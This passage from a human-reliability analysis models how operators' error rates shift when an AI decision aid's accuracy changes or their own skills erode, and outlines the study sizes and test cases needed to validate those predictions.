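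An HEP can also go out of date when the aid changes. If the cases become harder and the 96% aid drops to 85% accuracy, operators who haven't noticed will keep their criteria at −0.75 and +0.75. They will still follow 40% of the aid's errors, but it will make almost four times as many, so total error will rise from 5.5% to 9.4%. At 60% accuracy, total error would reach 18.4%, and operators would do better without the aid. If the aid instead improved from 85% to 96%, operators who kept their old criteria would have an error rate of 8.8%, so the organisation would see less than half of the expected benefit until they adjusted.

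Operators' performance may change even if the aid stays the same. Stein warns that reviewers who use a reliable AI system for months or years may stop sampling the underlying evidence and lose the skills needed to check it. Sampling less evidence would lower d' while the aid is on, and losing skills would lower it even when the aid is off. Repeating the unaided sessions at intervals would show whether skill has declined, and comparing them with aided sessions would show whether operators are looking less carefully. The analyst should also recalculate the HEPs after a software update, a new alarm threshold or a change in the base rate.

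### What validation would require

In a fair test, the analyst would estimate d' and the criteria with some aids, then publish predictions for a different aid before collecting any data on it. The new data should include all four error rates in the procedure's first table, since a model can predict the total correctly while getting the individual rates wrong. The analyst should also compare the predictions with simpler ones, such as a fixed HEP for each branch. If the simpler predictions are just as accurate, the extra measurements are not worth making.

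The number of aid errors determines how large the test must be. A researcher would need about 240 aid errors at each level of accuracy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 28% rate of following wrong advice from a 40% rate. That requires about 1,600 cases with the 85% aid and 6,000 with the 96% aid, and both totals rise if each participant contributes many cases.

The participants should be trained operators with their normal workload, and some of the aid's errors should come from real failures instead of random assignment. Researchers should also change the aid's accuracy partway through, with and without telling the operators, to measure how quickly they adjust their criteria. Once the aid is in service, the organisation can insert test cases with known answers and compare the observed errors with the predictions. It would need to make this comparison separately for cases where the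 aid was right and cases where it was wrong, because an aid with 96% accuracy is right 24 times for every time it is wrong.
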